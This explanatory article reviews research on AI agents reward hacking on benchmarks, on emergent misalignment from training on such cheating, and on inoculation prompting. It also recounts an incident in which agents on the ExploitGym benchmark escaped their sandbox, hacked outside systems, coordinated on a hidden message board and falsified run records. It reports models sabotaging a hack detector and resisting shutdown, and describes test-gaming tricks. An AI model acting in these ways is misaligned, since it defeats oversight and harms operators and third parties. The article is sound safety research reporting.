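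Removing the fix from the git history of one SWE-Bench Pro task stopped the recorded exploit from working. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven new attempts found it. After that copy was deleted, new attempts by two models did not reach the protected material, and one passed legitimately.

Another task, from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, asked agents to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot arm from its 3D parts. Three models had each found the published description in a different place online, so the researchers cut off all outside internet access instead of blocking one address. Each model then tried three more times, and only Claude Fable 5 passed, once. The repaired task is therefore much harder but still possible. If no agent had passed, the researchers would not have known whether they had removed the shortcut or made the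 task unsolvable.

Luo and colleagues made only three such repairs, and their result holds for the agents and the number of attempts they tried. Cutting off the internet also changes what a task measures, because programming without being able to consult documentation is a different job.

### How much depends on the model

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by averaging the share of runs with cheating in each of 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven lowest rates are all for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 per cent, so models from one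 company can differ greatly.

Twenty-five scenarios are enough to establish a difference as large as the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The cheating rate in any scenario cannot exceed 100 per cent, so Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of them to reach its average. GPT-6.2 Astra's average is what a model would get by cheating in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the others.

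Small differences are much less informative. A model that always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23 would score 8.0 per cent, and so would one that cheated in 8 per cent of its runs in every scenario. Changing one or two scenarios could reverse the order of models with similar scores. A perfect score also wouldn't prove much about other situations. A model that never cheated in 25 scenarios drawn at random from a larger collection might still cheat in up to about 11 per cent of that collection, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

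Gray Swan did not draw its scenarios at random from everyday work, so its rates do not estimate how often users will encounter cheating. The rates also include behavior other than unearned passes. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

How often a model takes one kind of shortcut may be a poor guide to how often it takes another. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni gave four of their models two other tests of reward hacking. All four cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, where the only way to pass is to violate the instructions, and on at most 2 per cent of the tasks in the other test. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three models, but cheated least on *ImpossibleBench*.

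## What training on gameable tests does to behaviour elsewhere

A model that learns to pass coding tests without writing the code might do so only on tests like those it trained on. It might also look for loopholes in other work, or behave badly in situations that have nothing to do with tests. Researchers have found some evidence for each outcome, but results vary a good deal between models and experiments.

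### From one loophole to another

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether models that had learned to cheat on arithmetic puzzles would also cheat on programming problems. The models cheated on HumanEval, a set of short exercises, and did so less often on harder problems from LeetCode, an interview practice site for programmers. The researchers think the harder problems made cheating more difficult, so the lower rate may not mean the models were less inclined to try.

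*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, describes coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty checker. Researchers trained models on some of the exploits and tested them on others. After training, OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS models exploited the new checkers more often, whether or not they were prompted to. Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked, so they had apparently become better at exploiting loopholes without becoming more inclined to do it.

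Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, looked for effects beyond cheating. They wrote more than a thousand short conversations in which a user sets a harmless task, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and says how it will be graded. The assistant exploits the grading method instead of doing the task well. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, a smaller version of it and two Qwen models to imitate these answers.

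The models went on to game new tasks and preferred less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also changed in ways unrelated to grading, such as fantasising about setting up a dictatorship and trying to avoid being shut down. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues had described it earlier in models trained to write insecure code without telling the user.

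Taylor and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. Their models learned by imitating written answers, whereas a model in reinforcement learning has to produce the cheating itself before training can reward it. The examples also show an assistant that knowingly serves its user badly, so GPT-4.1 may have learned to play that character rather than learned that a particular shortcut earns a high score.

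### Anthropic's coding experiment

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks from the company's real training runs. They chose tasks whose tests had known weaknesses. For instance, a program could end before any test could fail, or return an object that counts as equal to anything.

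In one version of the experiment, the researchers described these tricks to the model in the training prompt. In the other, they left the tricks out of the prompt and first trained the model on synthetic documents, such as invented articles and blog posts, that discussed them.

After the model learned to cheat, it did worse on six other tests of its behaviour. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program in 12 per cent of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat-style conversations made it behave well in chats, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

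The three remedies that worked were closing the loopholes, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last took a single line in the prompt. With that line, the model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of the tasks, but its misalignment scores fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

How a model learned of the tricks may greatly affect whether using them changes its behaviour elsewhere. From documents about reward hacking, a model can learn that the tricks belong to one category, and perhaps that untrustworthy systems use them. If a prompt describes a trick and forbids it, every use of the trick is an act of disobedience. A model that finds the same loophole by itself may learn neither of these things, and some attempts to produce that change with reinforcement learning alone have failed.

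### Reproducing it with open models

Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), a team at AISI, rebuilt it with public models and tasks in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on programming-contest problems with three planted weaknesses.

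When the prompt described the tricks and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to use them under most training settings. When the models knew of the tricks only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, the Olmo models learned to cheat but the GPT-OSS models did not.

The effect on other behaviour was inconsistent. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses from the four document-trained runs that learned to cheat. In the colleague test, the model is a trading assistant that could gain influence by falsely accusing a human manager of a compliance violation. In the monitoring test, it learns that a system for detecting misaligned models is about to start operating, and has information it could use to prevent this.

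| Run | Average of six tests | Colleague test | Monitoring test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8 | 65 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0 | 39 | 10 |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3 | 25 | 9 |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

The colleague test accounted for 84 per cent of the first run's average and, judging by the figures, the model showed no misalignment on two of the six tests. The change was therefore much narrower than in Anthropic's model. The smaller Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned when trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed, so cheating may not explain all of its misalignment score. Training on the documents alone had already raised the scores of two of the four models, an effect Anthropic had not found.

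The rates in the two studies are not directly comparable because Golechha and colleagues switched to a stricter judge, after finding that the original judges sometimes counted gibberish or confusion from small models as misalignment.

Six months later, the effect appeared more clearly in a larger model. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems, adapted from *ImpossibleBench*, that the model could pass only by cheating. The prompt included hints about how to cheat. They repeated the training five times because results can vary considerably between runs. They also trained models on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed.

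They combined the colleague and monitoring tests with eight measures from an automated audit, in which one model invents difficult situations and another scores the responses. Misalignment rose at about the time a model began to cheat during training, and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. This is good evidence that learning to cheat causes the increase, at least for this model and these tasks.

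### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting is the practice of telling a model during training that an unwanted behaviour is acceptable. Two papers of that name introduced it in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Inoculation Prompting* that the instruction works by reducing what the model has to learn. If a model already shows a behaviour because the prompt asks for it, training puts less pressure on the model to show it everywhere.

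Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) express the idea as a simple mathematical model, in which k is the share of a change learned with the instruction present that carries over when it is absent. Suppose an AI model cheats on 10 per cent of tasks normally and 90 per cent when told that it may, and that training rewards cheating until the rate reaches 100 per cent. Training without the instruction adds 90 points to the rate on ordinary prompts. Training with the instruction adds only 10 points to the rate when it is present, so if k is 0.5, the rate on ordinary prompts rises by 5 points.

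By the same arithmetic, if the training is also meant to teach a useful skill, such as writing clear code, only half of the improvement in that skill carries over. Wichers and colleagues therefore keep their instructions as simple as possible, to make k larger.

This account does not fully explain Anthropic's result, in which the model kept cheating almost all the time but largely stopped misbehaving in other ways. A likely explanation is that the instruction changed what the model learned from cheating. A model that cheats against its developer's wishes may learn that it is the kind of system that defies people, but it has no reason to learn this when cheating is allowed.

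The replications disagree about how well permission to cheat works. Jose and Stastny added lines such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" to the training prompt. Their models still learned to cheat, but scored about the same on misalignment as models that never had. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit. They trained Olmo 7B once with each of six prompts, and the highest scores on the colleague and monitoring tests came from models with permission. But one run per prompt is weak evidence, and they used a training setting that they later associated with less misalignment in general, which would have left less for permission to prevent.

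Permission may also hide a problem without removing it. Tan and colleagues note that a model might learn to show the behaviour only when something in the prompt triggers it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that several common remedies can conceal emergent misalignment in this way, so a model could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training.

Developers would like a way to permit reward hacking that does not depend on controlling every training prompt. Jose and Stastny tried to give this permission beforehand with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed to adopt this view. Its responses praised reward hacking, defended that position in debate and approved of its own cheating.

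The documents nevertheless increased misalignment. After the same reinforcement learning, the four models trained on them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, while the five given neither documents nor permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The document-trained models had scored somewhat higher even before reinforcement learning, mostly on the monitoring test, but the difference remained significant when the researchers left that test out.

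In a further experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote documents claiming that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences, a link the model had not previously made. Models trained on these documents and then taught to cheat did give more answers that judged actions this way. This suggests that the documents could create a new association but not override the old one between cheating and bad character, which the model had presumably absorbed from far more text. They acknowledge that they tested only one model, and that more or better documents might override the old association.

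The experiment shows that developers can be misled if they check such training by asking the model what it thinks of reward hacking. This model's answers would have suggested that the training had worked, and only the later training exposed the failure.

### An evaluation with tasks nobody could solve

In July 2026, OpenAI tested two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent has to use a named weakness in a piece of software to capture a flag. During the tests, agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at OpenAI, Hugging Face and one other service.

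OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. The same day, two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Both reports describe how agents that should have worked separately began to leave each other messages on an improvised board, where they shared ways to cheat.

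Both reports treat the difficulty of the tasks as central to the explanation. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. The weakness named in a task sometimes cannot be used to get the flag, and the benchmark's makers could not always tell this in advance. They estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Only 22 per cent remain unsolved, so either the estimate is too high or models have obtained some flags by another route.

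Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer. This may be partly because they had more time to find it, since an agent that solves its task quickly stops early. The same applies to the comparison between solved and unsolved tasks. Stuck agents were the ones that looked for other routes, but the figures don't show how much of this came from frustration with the task and how much from having more time.

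### The check that did not exist

Less than four hours after finding the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. Submitting that flag would have earned full marks, but the agents thought it would not. Their instructions limited them to the named weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. They also concluded from the benchmark's paper that a grader would check their method against the record of each run.

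OpenAI's grader looked only at the flag, not at how the agents obtained it. The agents spent several days trying to defeat process grading that existed only in their reasoning, so the effort could not raise their scores.

The agents' response shows a risk of grading the process when the intended process cannot succeed. An agent given an impossible task could not follow the rule, so it could satisfy the grader it imagined only by faking the evidence. Agents researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and the investigators found falsified outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases the investigators noticed were small trials of the technique, and they found no sign that agents had managed to rewrite earlier parts of the record.

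Agents often recognised that they had gone beyond the task. One noted that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

This differs in some ways from what Anthropic saw in its experiment. The ExploitGym agents mostly reasoned about passing and about helping each other, and when they tried to deceive, the target was nearly always an automated check. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents, so they weren't simply maximising their own scores. Many of these agents had already seen their flag and believed they were disqualified, so they thought they had little to lose.

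### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI reports that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, which led them to Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main purpose was to learn how the grader worked. METR and Redwood told Fortune that nearly all the effort went into making the flags look legitimate (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

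The investigators examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. A model classified each agent's motives from its reasoning, and an agent could have several. It classified 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as seeking a solution or the records of earlier attempts. When the model assigned each agent one main motive, the grader accounted for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The two motives overlap, since records of earlier attempts could also reveal how the grader worked. OpenAI's description is therefore more incomplete than wrong.

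The independent report has better evidence on motive because it draws on and quotes the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI's report quotes essentially none of it, which Mowshowitz (2026) criticises in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. Forlini points out that OpenAI also left out the prompt it gave the agents.

But the investigation was narrow. OpenAI set the dates, and almost all the evidence comes from July 7 to 13. The investigators had six days at the company and could not run the main model, an internal prototype responsible for about 95 per cent of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. To get through the material, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the incident. They found mistakes in its work and suspect that it was sometimes biased in the agents' favour.

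They also studied only agents that had used the board. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used it, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The transcripts cannot show what agents that didn't use the board did when they met an impossible task, and some may have stopped and reported that the task was impossible.

### What earlier training may have contributed

The independent investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour, so the only evidence on that question comes from OpenAI. The company was using ExploitGym to measure the models, not to train them, so the agents must have either had these habits already or worked out what to do during the test.

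OpenAI reviewed millions of records from training and evaluation and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the prototype. Most of the cheating involved looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, the agent had to give a post a particular time, but the tools provided couldn't do this. The agent made the change outside those tools and was rewarded.

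In May, some training tasks were accidentally impossible because they depended on files the agents could not reach, and some agents began leaving notes for others in shared storage. OpenAI says the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant during one training run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. It suspects this grew out of legitimate teamwork training, in which agents learn to divide up a task.

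These findings show that training rewarded similar behaviour and that the behaviour became more common, but not that the rewards caused the July incident. The prototype was more persistent than other models, had very large budgets and faced tasks it could not complete, and any of these might have been enough to cause it. OpenAI says only that the rewards can reinforce such behaviour, and that earlier experience with improvised messages "likely" made the board a more obvious idea.

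A direct test would train two copies of the model identically, except that only one could use the loopholes, and then give both the same impossible tasks. This would now be difficult with the prototype because OpenAI has deactivated it and closed it to its own researchers. The company did run a simpler experiment on the effect of context. When a model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives customers, its tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than a hundredth of the original rate in some preliminary tests. The models therefore did not apply what they had learned equally in every context.

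OpenAI now plans to monitor models' reasoning during training as well as testing, and to intervene when misbehaviour passes set limits. It admits that misbehaviour can be hard to distinguish from acceptable behaviour, because users often want an agent to find unexpected shortcuts.

### No credit for stopping

An ExploitGym agent that correctly concluded its task was impossible would have scored zero, the same as one that made no attempt. Any other route with some chance of passing had a higher expected score. Factual questions that give no credit for "I don't know" create the same problem, but an agent has many more ways to keep trying than a model that can only guess.

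A benchmark could give credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. Suppose 22 per cent of tasks are impossible and an agent can solve 60 per cent of the rest. An honest attempt scores 0.47 points on average, while declaring the task impossible at the start would score at most 0.22, so the agent has no reason to give up early. If it tries and fails, the chance that the task is impossible rises to about 41 per cent. Reporting the task as impossible would then score an average of 0.41 points with full credit, more than a cheat with a 30 per cent chance of success. With half credit, it would score only 0.21, less than the cheat.

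To give models credit for stopping on impossible tasks, the grader has to know which tasks are impossible, and nobody knows that for ExploitGym. If OpenAI gave credit for stopping on all 198 unsolved tasks, it would also reward models for giving up on some that are merely hard. Designers can avoid this problem by including deliberately impossible tasks, as *ImpossibleBench* does. However, GPT-5 often cheated on that benchmark's longer tasks even when told to stop.
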